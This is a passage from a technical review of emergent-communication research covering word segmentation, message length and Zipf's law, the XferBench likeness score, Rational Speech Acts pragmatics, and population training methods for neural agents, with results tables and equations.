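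They also give another explanation, that the rule simply makes messages more compressible. This is plausible because the rule reduces the number of possible nine-character messages from 8<sup>9</sup>, or about 134 million, to 8 × 4<sup>8</sup>, or about 524,000, and allows only 32 of the 64 possible pairs of neighbouring characters. Byte-pair encoding would therefore need fewer units even for meaningless messages that obeyed the rule. A comparison with random messages of that kind would help separate the two explanations.

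A second test is also open to doubt. The researchers calculated bag-of-symbols disentanglement for the units and for single characters, then divided the first score by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the units match attributes better than characters do. The average ratio was above 1 in every version, which they take as confirmation of double articulation. But under the rule in the 42 × 2 × 3 version, only three of the seven successful codes had a ratio above 1. Random codes also averaged 8.3, because the ratio becomes very large when the score for single characters is close to zero.

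### Comparison with Spanish and Arabic verbs

Spanish and Arabic verb tables fit the same format: the root, tense and person are the meaning, and the verb form is the message. Gilberti and colleagues drew 50 sets of verb forms from each language. In the 42 × 2 × 3 version, only one learned code, with a topographic similarity of 0.51, reached the range of the human languages. Even by this rough measure, most learned codes are less systematic than real verb forms.

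Byte-pair encoding and a second method of finding pieces, described below, found meaningful units in up to 76% of the Spanish verb sets but at most 8% of the Arabic ones. Both methods look only for unbroken stretches, as does CSAR, Boldt and Mortensen's algorithm for finding morphemes. An analyst who used these tools on a learned code whose roots are broken up, as in Arabic, could wrongly conclude that it had no parts.

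To test for fusion, the researchers treated two attributes as one combined attribute and recalculated topographic similarity. The score drops sharply if a code has separate pieces for tense and person, but stays level or rises if the code fuses them. In the 42 × 2 × 3 version, the best pair to combine was the two grammatical attributes in six of eight codes, compared with two or three expected by chance. Human languages also prefer to fuse grammatical attributes, possibly because this adds few forms to learn. Fusing the two grammatical attributes raises the number of forms from 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 × 3 = 6, whereas fusing the root with the three-valued attribute would raise it from 45 to 126.

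The degree of fusion is harder to judge. In that version, combining attributes barely changed the score on average (−0.008). Some fusion would produce this result, but so would a lack of structure, since random codes also show no change.

### Which forms are easier to learn

A new partner benefits from human-like morphology only if it makes the code easier to learn. Gilberti and colleagues tested whether it does by training new receivers on hand-written codes. For three attributes whose values are written abc, hij and xyz, the concatenative code sends abchijxyz and the fully interleaved code sends ahxbiycjz. The table gives the average number of passes through the training data a receiver needed to exceed 99% accuracy.

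| Hand-written code | Topographic similarity | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenative | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| Partly interleaved | 0.62 | 3.9 |
| Fully interleaved | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| Concatenative, pieces of varying length | 0.45 | 10.0 |
| Two attributes fused | 0.24 | 29.1 |
| Random | 0.00 | More than 100 |

Receivers learned concatenative and interleaved codes equally fast. These networks therefore have no built-in preference for unbroken pieces, unlike what studies have found in human learners. Fusion is common in human languages, but it slowed learning about sixfold because the receiver had to learn a separate piece for every combination of two values. In a more extreme code, the pieces overlapped completely and the sender added their characters together, much like the sum-and-difference codes that Korbak's team wrote. This code followed a simple rule, yet receivers hadn't learned it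 after 100 passes.

Resetting the receiver every 100 passes to favour codes that are easy to learn, much as Li and Bowling had done to make codes more compositional, didn't make the learned codes more concatenative either. This fits the table, since a new receiver gains nothing from unbroken pieces.

### Finding word boundaries

The other method of finding pieces comes from the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed in the 1950s that word boundaries can be found from sounds alone. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* illustrates this with the phrase "he's quicker". For each opening stretch of the phrase, one counts how many different sounds could come next in some English sentence. The count is low inside a word and rises at the end of one. If 14 sounds could follow the first two sounds of the phrase and 29 could follow the first three, which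 make up "he", a boundary belongs after "he" as long as the count after the fourth sound is no higher than 29.

The modern version replaces the count with entropy, which also reflects how likely each continuation is. Entropy tends to fall as a word goes on, and a rise marks a probable boundary. For example, the letter after "elephan" is easy to predict. Researchers call this regularity Harris's articulation scheme.

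In *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023), Ueda, Ishii and Miyao tested whether learned protocols satisfy Harris's scheme. The protocols met some of its preconditions, but the resulting segments didn't appear to be meaningful. The test of meaning was based on double articulation. If the segments are words, messages about similar objects should share segments more reliably than they share single characters. Topographic similarity should therefore be higher when measured over segments than over characters, but in the learned protocols it was lower.

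Gilberti and colleagues repeated this result and then applied the same test to their hand-written concatenative code, which consists entirely of meaningful pieces. That code also failed, scoring 0.36 for segments and 0.61 for characters, so the test can't show that learned protocols lack words. They also argue that the protocols follow Harris's scheme, since their segments pass the ratio test. But random codes pass the ratio test too, so it is safer to conclude only that the earlier negative result no longer stands, and not that the protocols have words.

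### Long messages for common meanings

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this pattern appears when a sender and receiver communicate about 1,000 inputs. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, including the one that ends the message, and longer messages were not penalized.

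The agents succeeded, but nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most frequent inputs had the longest messages. The next table gives average lengths for an alphabet of 40 symbols, weighted by how often each input or word occurs.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Arabic (1,000 most frequent words) | 3.14 |
| English (1,000 most frequent words) | 3.68 |
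| Learned, with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Learned, no penalty | 29.40 |

The preference for length came from the receiver. Untrained senders produced messages no longer than random typing would. But untrained receivers represented the long learned messages as further apart from each other than they did random strings, the shortest possible code or human words. Longer messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and the sender had no penalty for using them. In an earlier experiment with an artificial language, people also preferred longer words when those took no extra effort.

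Chaabouni and colleagues then added a loss penalty proportional to message length. The agents gave frequent inputs shorter messages, as in human languages, but fewer runs succeeded, and when the penalty was too strong the agents couldn't learn to communicate at all.

In 2020, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux developed a gentler version called LazImpa. Its "lazy" sender faces a penalty on length that grows as the pair becomes more accurate. Its "impatient" receiver, like CELEBI's, tries to identify the input after every symbol. Together the two changes produced codes close to the shortest possible. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) draws the general lesson that agents recover the human pattern once they have biases that mimic how people speak and listen.

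In *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023), Ueda and Taniguchi show that the usual training objective contains a hidden assumption about which messages are likely before training starts. Their experiments suggest that this assumption also keeps protocols from following either Zipf's law of abbreviation or Harris's scheme. Replacing it with a better-chosen assumption gave more natural segments.

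### Scoring likeness by transfer

A protocol might match human language in word length and differ in everything else. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, proposed a single score for overall likeness. It rests on an observation from machine translation that a network trained on one language learns a second more easily if the two are similar. The benchmark works as follows:

1. A small language model of about 65 million parameters trains on 15 million symbols of messages from the protocol.
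2. The program erases what the model has learned about individual symbols and keeps the rest.
3. The model trains on two million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text in a human language, then predicts unseen text in that language.
4. The program repeats the third step for ten languages, from Basque to Urdu, and averages the prediction errors.

A lower score means better prediction. The scores look close together because they are logarithmic. A model with a score of 5.18 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 178 equally likely tokens, and one with 5.43 as if it were choosing among 228.

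| First training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.18 |
| Hindi | 5.25 |
| Best learned protocol | 5.30 |
| Artificial nested brackets | 5.34 |
| Protocol from Mu and Goodman's concept game with shapes | 5.38 |
| None | 5.43 |
| Random symbols | 5.50 |

Pretraining on any of the seven human languages in the test gave better scores than pretraining on any learned protocol, and pretraining on any learned protocol gave better scores than no pretraining. The scores also correlated well with results on English-to-French translation, so they reflect more than one narrow task.

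A higher score does not mean that messages match concepts better. Mu and Goodman's concept game produced much more systematic messages than an ordinary game, but its protocol scored about the same as one from a toy game with four attributes. Boldt and Mortensen warn that a fully compositional code could be poor training material. If objects are equally common and each value has its own symbol, all symbols occur equally often, as in random text. Training on random text did worse than no training.

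XferBench takes only the text of the messages as input, not their meanings. In the four-object game, with equally common objects, all 24 one-to-one codes produce the same text, with aa, ab, ba and bb in equal shares, so XferBench would give the compositional and holistic codes identical scores.

### The search for the most human-like protocol

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, optimized protocols for this score. Their search program ran more than a thousand versions of an ordinary referential game, varying the vocabulary, message length, number of attributes, network size and learning rate, and used earlier results to choose the next settings. To save time, it scored each protocol on Danish alone, because the Danish score predicts the full score almost perfectly.

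The three best protocols beat all earlier protocols as well as Hindi, but remained far from the other human languages. Hindi is an unusual case because the tokenizer needed more than twice as many tokens for it as for the same text in French, so a fixed number of tokens covered much less text in Hindi.

The best settings were far larger than usual. The top protocol described objects with 11 attributes, in messages of 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 9,721. The best agents used about 1,000 different symbols, whereas only one of eight earlier systems used more than 70. The symbols in high-scoring protocols also tended to be hard to predict, meaning they had high entropy. But protocols from a search that maximised entropy did clearly worse, so high entropy alone wasn't enough.

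The protocols still differed clearly from human language in word frequency. Human vocabularies have a long tail of rare words, but in these protocols many symbols were about equally frequent and the rest almost never occurred. Boldt and Mortensen consider this unsurprising, since every object in the game was equally common.

### New partners and human readers

None of this work on verb forms, message length and XferBench includes a test with agents from separate runs or with human readers. A calculation shows that giving more common inputs shorter messages would barely help agents from separate runs understand each other. Suppose that two such agents both use the shortest possible code for Chaabouni and colleagues' 1,000 inputs, with 40 symbols including the end symbol. The most common input gets the only message of length one, which is the end symbol alone. The next 39 inputs share 39 messages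 of length two, and the other 960 share 1,521 messages of length three. Message length doesn't determine which input gets which message within each group. If each run assigns them at random, the two agents understand each other in about 14.5% of rounds, while always guessing the most common input would succeed in 13.4%.

Bullard's team had the same problem with messages of equal cost. A law about word length doesn't break such ties, so the team needed a method like QED.

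People, unlike the networks, seem to benefit from unbroken pieces, so a pressure towards concatenation might help a human reader without helping a new network. A study could test this by teaching people two codes for the same objects, one concatenative and one interleaved, and comparing their progress with each.

Statistical likeness to human language could make messages harder to read. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* describes a system that learns to translate agents' messages into English without paired examples, and it checks the translations against image captions. Its analysis suggests that translation may become less accurate as messages use a wider vocabulary and become less predictable, both of which the search for high XferBench scores favoured.

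## Pragmatic sensitivity

When a teacher says that some of the boys in a class went to the party, most listeners conclude that at least one boy stayed away, because a helpful teacher would otherwise have said "all". Taken literally, the sentence would still be true if every boy had gone. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from the literal meaning of a sentence to what the speaker meant in a particular context. *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue that agents lose efficiency when they take messages only literally. Agents that reason like the teacher's listeners might tell apart candidates that their code usually fails to distinguish, and perhaps understand a new partner.

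An agent is pragmatically sensitive if its symbols have stable literal meanings and it considers the context and the other party's alternatives when choosing or interpreting a message. Changing messages with the context isn't enough, because an agent whose symbols have no stable meaning does that too. For example, the two-symbol senders that reached 99% accuracy must have given the same photograph different symbols depending on the picture beside it.

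Two checks separate the cases. In the first, the experimenter keeps the target and changes the distractors. A pragmatically sensitive sender will switch to another message if that message now identifies the target better. In the second, the experimenter removes the distractors. The message should still be true of the target, and a receiver that sees no candidates should still learn something about the target. The two-symbol senders pass the first check but fail the second. A sender with one fixed message for each object fails the first and passes the second.

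### The Rational Speech Acts model

The standard mathematical account of this reasoning is the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, a chapter of a web textbook, starts it from a literal listener $L_0$, who knows only which objects a word is true of. Let $[\![u]\!](o)$ be 1 if the word $u$ is true of the object $o$ and 0 otherwise, and let $P(o)$ be the probability of the object before anyone speaks. Then

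$$L_0(o \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](o)\,P(o).$$

A speaker $S_1$ chooses words by how well they would work on the literal listener, minus a cost $C(u)$ for the effort of saying them. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker prefers the best word:

$$S_1(u \mid o) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(o \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

Finally, a pragmatic listener $L_1$ works backwards from the word to the object that would have made this speaker choose it:

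$$L_1(o \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid o)\,P(o).$$

Take a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely, and a speaker who can say one of four words at no cost. "Blue" leaves the literal listener with two equally likely objects, while "circle" leaves only one. With $\alpha = 1$, the speaker's choices have these probabilities:

| Target | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
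| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", the blue square gets a weight of 1/2 and the blue circle a weight of 1/3, so the probability of the blue square is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6.$$

The literal listener's probability was 0.5. The listener infers that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". With $\alpha = 2$ the probability rises to 0.71, and it approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

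Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, report that extended versions of the model capture vagueness, irony and metaphor. Its fit to people in simple reference games is harder to interpret. The best-known test found a correlation of 0.99 between the model's predictions and listeners' judgments, but Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, questioned how much the pragmatic step contributes to this fit. In the example, the literal and pragmatic listeners agree completely on "green" and "circle" and differ by only 0.1 on "blue" and "square", so people who took every word literally would also fit the model well.

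People also use knowledge that the RSA model leaves out. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) had 21 students play a grid game with a programmed partner. The student knew which of five items was the target and could name one feature, such as "circle". In some rounds, a barrier lengthened the partner's path to one of the other items. Students then signaled as if that item could not be the target, and in the easier rounds 91.4% of their choices were the feature that distinguished the target from the remaining items. A simulated RSA speaker that also counted steps never chose that feature, because it still considered the far item a likely interpretation and a mistake that would take many steps. An agent that expected people to signal like this speaker would misinterpret them.

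### Adding reasoning to a trained protocol

Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, left the learned protocol unchanged and had the agents reason about each other only at test time. The sender and receiver first trained on pictures of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, with one distractor per round. The sender's message depended only on the target, not on the distractor. The messages mostly conveyed colour, with some information about location. The agents got 90.1% of test rounds right, but only 53.0% of the roughly 200 rounds in which both objects had the same or a similar colour.

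Kang and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning, all starting from the trained networks' probabilities:

- In one-sided reasoning, the sender predicts the receiver's choice and picks its most usual message that should work. The receiver doesn't reason.
- In RSA reasoning, both agents update in turn. The sender multiplies its usual probability for each message by the receiver's probability of choosing correctly, and the receiver then updates on the sender's new probabilities.
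- Iterated best response works the same way, except that at each step an agent puts all its probability on the single best option.
- In game-theoretic reasoning, the agents compare complete plans. A sender's plan has a message for each candidate, and a receiver's plan has a candidate for each message. Two plans earn a payoff only if they communicate every candidate correctly, and the payoff is higher the closer they are to the agents' habits. If no equilibrium is best for both agents, they look for a message that stands for the same candidate in every equilibrium that uses it.

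The next table gives the percentage of rounds won. In the right-hand column, each agent reasoned with an imperfect imitation of its partner.

| Reasoning | All rounds | Similar colours | Similar colours, imperfect model of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 53.0 | |
| One-sided | 90.6 | 55.6 | 53.0 |
| RSA | 90.7 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| Iterated best response | 95.6 | 80.6 | 68.6 |
| Game-theoretic | 98.8 | 94.0 | 69.9 |

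One-sided reasoning hardly helped because the receiver wasn't sensitive enough to recognise the useful new messages the sender sometimes found. RSA also helped little, and Kang and colleagues conclude that firm choices work better here than graded probabilities.

The successful methods relied on distinctions that the code already contained but the sender rarely made. Before it used game-theoretic reasoning, the sender described almost all yellow and white objects as okccc. With this reasoning, it sent okdcc for some white objects and okncc for some yellow objects on the right. Its messages also became less typical. In successful rounds with similar colours, the average probability that the sender's trained network gave to the message fell from 0.56 to 0.36. An analyst's dictionary built from ordinary rounds would therefore cover these messages less well.

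The high scores also required each agent to have an exact copy of its partner's network. In the harder version, each agent built a model of its partner by imitating it for 100,000 rounds, until the model's outputs were about 97% similar to the partner's. Kang and colleagues call the two best methods fairly robust to this change, yet game-theoretic reasoning lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. An agent meeting a stranger would have a far worse model.

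### Agents that learn to model each other

Yuan and colleagues made reasoning part of training instead. Their sender estimates what the receiver believes, predicts how each possible message would change those beliefs, and sends the message with the best predicted outcome. Training alternates between the agents, with one fixed while the other adapts, and each phase can add a step of reasoning. With the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, the sender first learns to say "circle" and "green" for the two objects with a unique feature. The receiver can then learn that "blue" must mean the blue square, since the sender would have said "circle" for the blue circle.

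In Yuan and colleagues' main test, each object was a set of numbers and each message was a single symbol. The agents identified the target 98.9% of the time among four candidates and 93.2% among seven. Yuan and colleagues also rebuilt two of the Lazaridou teams' systems. The one whose sender saw all the candidates but didn't model the receiver scored 96.8% and 80.8%, and the one whose sender saw only the target scored 79.1% and 64.2%.

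They also ran something close to both checks for pragmatic sensitivity. For this, they used the pictures of simple objects and first taught the agents a meaning for every symbol, such as one colour or one shape. After training, they tested whether each message was true of a target the agents had not trained on.

| | Four candidates: messages true of the target | Four candidates: rounds won | Seven candidates: messages true of the target | Seven candidates: rounds won |
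|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that model each other | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 87.9% |
| Sender that only sees the candidates | 74.5% | 97.0% | 79.1% | 88.8% |

Success rates were almost the same, but between a fifth and a quarter of the second sender's messages described the target falsely under the original meanings. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss this drift. The agents that modelled each other also adjusted to the context, with their sender tending to avoid naming an attribute that a distractor shared.

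Yuan and colleagues supplied the literal meanings in this experiment, so it shows that mutual modelling can preserve a vocabulary but not that it can create one. They attribute the stability partly to alternating training, because an agent that adapts to a fixed partner benefits from keeping whatever already works.

### Rewarding stable meanings directly

In 2024, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, tried to get stable meanings and use in context from one training objective, without giving the agents any words. They used about 25,000 photographs in which some 36 English speakers each had named one object. The agents never saw the names. In each round, both agents saw two objects from the same photograph, such as a batter and another baseball player, and only the sender knew which one was the target. Training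 maximised

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U] \;-\; \lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m_t - \hat{m}_t \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_C\,\tilde{I}.$$

The utility $U$ is 1 when the receiver picks the target and 0 otherwise. The middle term compares the sender's representation of the target, $m_t$, with the receiver's reconstruction of it from the message, $\hat{m}_t$, and the message is informative if the two are close. The term $\tilde{I}$ bounds the information that words carry about what the sender sees, which measures how complex the vocabulary is. The three weights add up to 1.

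The middle term brings in a reconstruction game, which rewards grouping similar inputs together, as the proof by Ben Zion and colleagues showed.

Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs with different weights and then ran a version of the check without distractors. In it, the sender saw only the target, and the receiver saw neither object and had to reconstruct the target from the word alone. They also measured how far the agents' words were from English naming, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no match.

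| Weight in training | Rounds won in context | Distance from English naming | Difference in vocabulary size from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on utility | 0.95 | 0.84 | 559 |
| All on informativeness | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| All on low complexity | 0.58 | 0.99 | 381 |
| The mix closest to English | 0.72 | 0.55 | 22 |

Agents trained only to win did best in context, but their messages had no usable meaning outside it. Their reconstruction error was 20, compared with 0.23 for the mix. The test is somewhat unfair because none of the agents had played with a hidden distractor before, but those trained for informativeness could still handle it.

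The best mix put 98% of the weight on informativeness, 1.5% on low complexity and 0.5% on utility. It won far fewer rounds than the agents trained only to win. The lower win rate seems to come mainly from keeping the vocabulary small, since some pairs trained with no weight on complexity won more than 90% of rounds and still reconstructed the target well. A stable code with thousands of words can therefore work well for a team of agents, but a person would have to learn many words to use it.

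Even the best mix matched English only moderately. The match improved to 0.45 for typical members of a category, such as an ordinary-looking giraffe, and the agents had extra words for unusual ones. Some human categories may also have come from the network that processed the photographs, which had been trained on labelled images. Gualdoni and colleagues argue that this had little effect, since most pairs of agents developed vocabularies unlike English despite using the same network.

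Context also affects how specific a message needs to be. "Circle" is enough when the other objects are squares, but among several circles a speaker may need "small blue circle". *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* compares protocols that agents learned with and without a shared context. Those learned with it were more effective and efficient but more ambiguous, because the sender could leave out details that the receiver could fill in. Adding RSA reasoning afterwards made communication more efficient only for protocols learned in a shared context. If this holds generally, engineers can't expect pragmatic reasoning to improve the efficiency of a protocol learned without shared context.

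### When people bother to be compositional

Context may also determine whether a code has meaningful parts. *Function shapes form* (Mankewitz and Hawkins, 2025) tested this with 450 pairs of people, who described abstract black shapes to each other in typed English. Each shape had a top piece and a bottom piece. In two of the three conditions, four tops and four bottoms combined to make 16 shapes, and each pair played 64 rounds with four shapes on the screen.

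In one of these conditions, the distractors shared pieces with the target, so the describer had to mention both the top and the bottom. In the other, the four shapes on the screen had no pieces in common, although the same pieces recurred in later rounds. By the final block, 89.7% of sampled descriptions in the first condition named both pieces, while 69.2% in the second named only one, as in "diamond bottom". A control group whose shapes never shared pieces described the whole shape 41.5% of the time and named a single piece 42.7% of the time.

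The objects had the same structure in both main conditions, so that structure alone wasn't enough to produce compositional descriptions. People used compositional descriptions when the alternatives on the screen required them. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' results on agents that faced larger candidate sets.

Because all the participants already spoke a compositional language, the experiment shows when people use compositional structure but not how it first develops. It also shows that economical messages can be ambiguous in other contexts. "Diamond bottom" identifies one shape among four with different bottoms, but it would leave four candidates among all 16. A pair that has adapted to easy contexts may therefore fail when a new game presents similar objects together.

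### Strangers need some shared meanings first

Reasoning about a partner can make up for missing information, but only if the two share some literal meanings. Suppose the RSA listener knows no word meanings and treats every word as true of every object. The literal listener then gives each of the three objects a probability of one third, whatever the word. The speaker has no reason to prefer any word for any object, so the pragmatic listener also gives each object one third. Unequal frequencies and costs don't help, because the speaker's preference for low-cost words is the same for every object.

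If the two agents have different meanings for the same word, pragmatic reasoning can make errors more likely. Suppose the speaker's word for "circle" is the listener's word for "blue", and the speaker uses it for the blue circle. A literal listener would give the right object a probability of 0.5. The pragmatic listener gives it 0.4, and a listener with a very high $\alpha$ gives it almost 0, because its model of the speaker predicts that anyone who meant the circle would have used the listener's own word for "circle".

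Learning about a partner works well when both sides share a vocabulary. Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, trained a speaker to describe one of two photographs by naming one attribute, such as "brown back" for a bird. There were 25 groups of 100 listeners, and each group tended to understand some attributes poorly. A listener that didn't understand an attribute usually guessed. The speaker kept a running summary of which attributes had led to wins and losses with the current listener, and used it to predict how well each attribute would work in the next round.

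At test time, the speaker played with new listeners from the same groups. Within 20 games, it learned which attributes they misunderstood, at least five times faster than a speaker that chose attributes at random while practising. With a colour-blind listener, it named colours at first and lost, but after 100 games it almost always named shapes or patterns.

The speaker could adapt so quickly because Corona and colleagues gave every agent the same list of attributes in advance, so the speaker had to learn only which ones the listener could perceive. It did much worse when speaker and listeners used different image-recognition networks, but still better than a speaker that named attributes at random. Agents from different designers, or an agent and a person, would also differ in this way.

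*Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) adapts a program that can already caption photographs in English to one listener. When four photographs were so similar that the program gave them all the same caption, training that included pragmatic reasoning quickly led to a separate label for each. With this reasoning, if the listener picks the right photograph, the program learns that the caption suits that photograph and that the listener doesn't think it suits the others.

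### Messages that only insiders understand

When two partners adapt their language to each other, they communicate better, but a third person can find them harder to understand. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, measured this with records of games in which groups of people described 12 abstract shapes to each other in English over six rounds. Other people and four open models that handle both images and text, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then read the descriptions and tried to pick the right shape.

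Without earlier rounds, the models did only slightly better than chance (8%), and people did much better. When a model could read the earlier rounds of the same game, with the correct answers, its accuracy rose to about 80%. With rounds from other groups' games it reached only 30 to 50%, so general practice at the task explained only part of the gain. People received less help than the models, since they learned only whether each of their own choices was right. The models are also small by today's standards, so stronger ones may do better without earlier rounds.

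Outsiders who read the rounds out of order, or without any history, generally did worse on descriptions from later rounds, when the groups had settled on their own shorthand. The messages became harder for others to understand even though all the groups started from ordinary English. When Tan and colleagues removed only the rounds about the shape in question, the models' accuracy was low again, even though the models still had the earlier rounds about other shapes in the same game. A newcomer thus had to see each expression in use, much as it would with a holistic code.

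## Shared conventions in populations and messages that resemble their referents

Two partners can use a shorthand that nobody else understands. In a large community, each member has to communicate with many people, so private habits should be harder to keep. Consistent with this, larger groups developed more systematic languages in experiments with people. Researchers therefore hoped that larger populations of networks would settle on codes less tied to one partner.

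### Why adding agents did little

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained 1, 10 or 50 sender-receiver pairs on a referential game with 1,024 candidates, matching senders with receivers at random at every step. On new ImageNet photographs, one pair succeeded 96.1% of the time, ten pairs 95.8% and 50 pairs 95.3%. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the figures were 89.0%, 91.1% and 90.7%. Training ten pairs together takes about as much computation as training ten pairs separately, so they also compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs. That pair scored 97.6% on ImageNet and 90.7% on faces, so the population of 50 pairs did worse than it on ImageNet and equally well on faces.

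*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) found no improvement from adding agents in a reconstruction game either. It attributes this to all the agents learning at the same speed, and tests populations whose agents learn at different speeds.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, offer a more basic explanation, which starts from the best possible receiver. When a receiver trains with many senders, its best reading of a message $m$ is

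$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\sum_i \pi_i(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\sum_i \pi_i(m \mid x')},$$

where $p(x)$ is how often object $x$ comes up and $\pi_i(m \mid x)$ is the probability that sender $i$ uses $m$ for it. This is Rita and colleagues' formula for a single sender, except that all the senders' habits are added together. The population therefore has the same kind of objective as one pair, however many agents it contains.

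That objective does not make the senders agree. Suppose one sender in the four-object game uses the messages aa, ab, ba and bb, and another uses cc, cd, dc and dd. A receiver that learns all eight messages never makes a mistake. Messages become ambiguous only if two senders use the same one for different objects, and there are usually enough possible messages to avoid that. Michel and colleagues allowed messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which gives about 10 trillion possible messages. With 10,000 objects, a billion senders could each have a private code with no overlap.

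Every so often during training, Chaabouni and colleagues picked a few senders at random and trained the others in this sample to reproduce the messages of the most successful one. With 50 pairs, this raised accuracy from 95.3% to 96.7% on ImageNet and from 90.7% to 92.8% on faces. The gains are consistent but small, and the best single pair still did better on ImageNet.

### Receivers that learn from one sender only

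Michel and colleagues instead changed who learns from whom, using a method they call partitioned training. They treat a sender and a receiver as the two halves of one agent, and train each receiver only on its own sender's messages. Senders still play with other agents' receivers and learn from the rewards.

If agent 1 sends aa for the red circle and agent 2 sends dd, agent 2's receiver will never learn what aa means, because it gets only dd. Agent 1's sender can increase its reward only by moving towards a message that agent 2's receiver already understands. The objective now has two parts, one for success between an agent's own sender and receiver, and one for success between agents. Without the second part, each agent would be an isolated sender-receiver pair.

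To test the method, they placed 20 agents in a ring and let each one train only with itself and its two neighbours. They then paired agents that had never trained together. The next table gives the percentage of rounds won.

| Inputs | Training | With training partners | With others in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Standard | 97 | 5 |
| Photographs | Partitioned | 100 | 96 |
| Lists of attributes | Standard | 100 | 8 |
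| Lists of attributes | Partitioned | 100 | 40 |

Under standard training on photographs, success fell almost to zero for agents two places apart on the ring. Under partitioned training, success declined slowly with distance and was still about 95% for agents on opposite sides. The result for lists of attributes was much weaker and varied widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

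Michel and colleagues used edit distance to measure how similar two senders' messages were, on a scale from 0 to 1. After partitioned training on photographs, agents that had never trained together scored only 0.37, yet they won 96% of rounds. A receiver can evidently handle messages that differ considerably from those of its own sender.

Partitioned training also changed the structure of the messages. In populations where all agents play with one another, standard training gave a topographic similarity of about 0.30 whether there were three agents or 20. With partitioned training, populations of 20 scored about 0.10 higher than populations of five. The score dropped when receivers had even a one-in-ten chance of learning from other senders. Compositionality was a by-product, since no part of the training explicitly encouraged it.

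### Agents that both speak and listen

People speak and listen, and what they hear affects what they say. Giving artificial agents both roles doesn't guarantee a shared code. Kondylidis and colleagues showed this in a very simple setting, where agents succeeded despite misunderstanding each other. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a shared code also isn't guaranteed in neural networks that have to move around and act.

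In their main game, two agents search a grid of 25 squares that holds two items. Each agent sees only the squares around it and learns the value of only one item. Both have to pick up the more valuable item at the same moment, and at every step each can send one of four symbols. Two agents that trained only with each other succeeded 98.7% of the time. An agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded 6.5% of the time, because it had learned to understand its partner's code but not the different code it used itself.

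Two changes fixed this. When agents played some of their training rounds with themselves (self-play), they succeeded 96.8% of the time both with their partner and with their own copy. When a third agent joined the training instead, the figures were 97.7% and 94.4%. In a ring of 15 agents trained with self-play, success fell gradually with the distance between two agents. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of a distant agent more than those of the neighbour it had trained with.

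In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) studied agreement directly in much larger populations. Their agents send a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In each round, a program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker. Both see the same candidates, but only the speaker knows which one is the target.

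Each agent has one network for candidates and one for symbols, and it uses both networks in both roles. Together they produce a similarity score for every candidate and symbol. A listener picks the candidate most similar to the symbol it has received. A speaker looks for a symbol that fits the target $t$ better than it fits the other candidates $e_j$, so it favours symbols $w$ with a high value of

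$$\delta(w) = \mathrm{sim}(t, w) - \log \sum_{j \neq t} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_j, w)\big).$$

The logarithm smoothly approximates the highest similarity among the other candidates. After a successful round, the speaker becomes more likely to reuse the symbol. The listener learns to connect the symbol with the right candidate and to imitate the speaker by raising the probability that it would have sent that symbol itself. No agent can access another's internal workings.

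Toquebiau and colleagues measure conventionality as the probability that two randomly chosen agents send the same symbol for the same target among the same candidates. If $u_w$ of the $N$ agents send symbol $w$, this is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_w u_w (u_w - 1).$$

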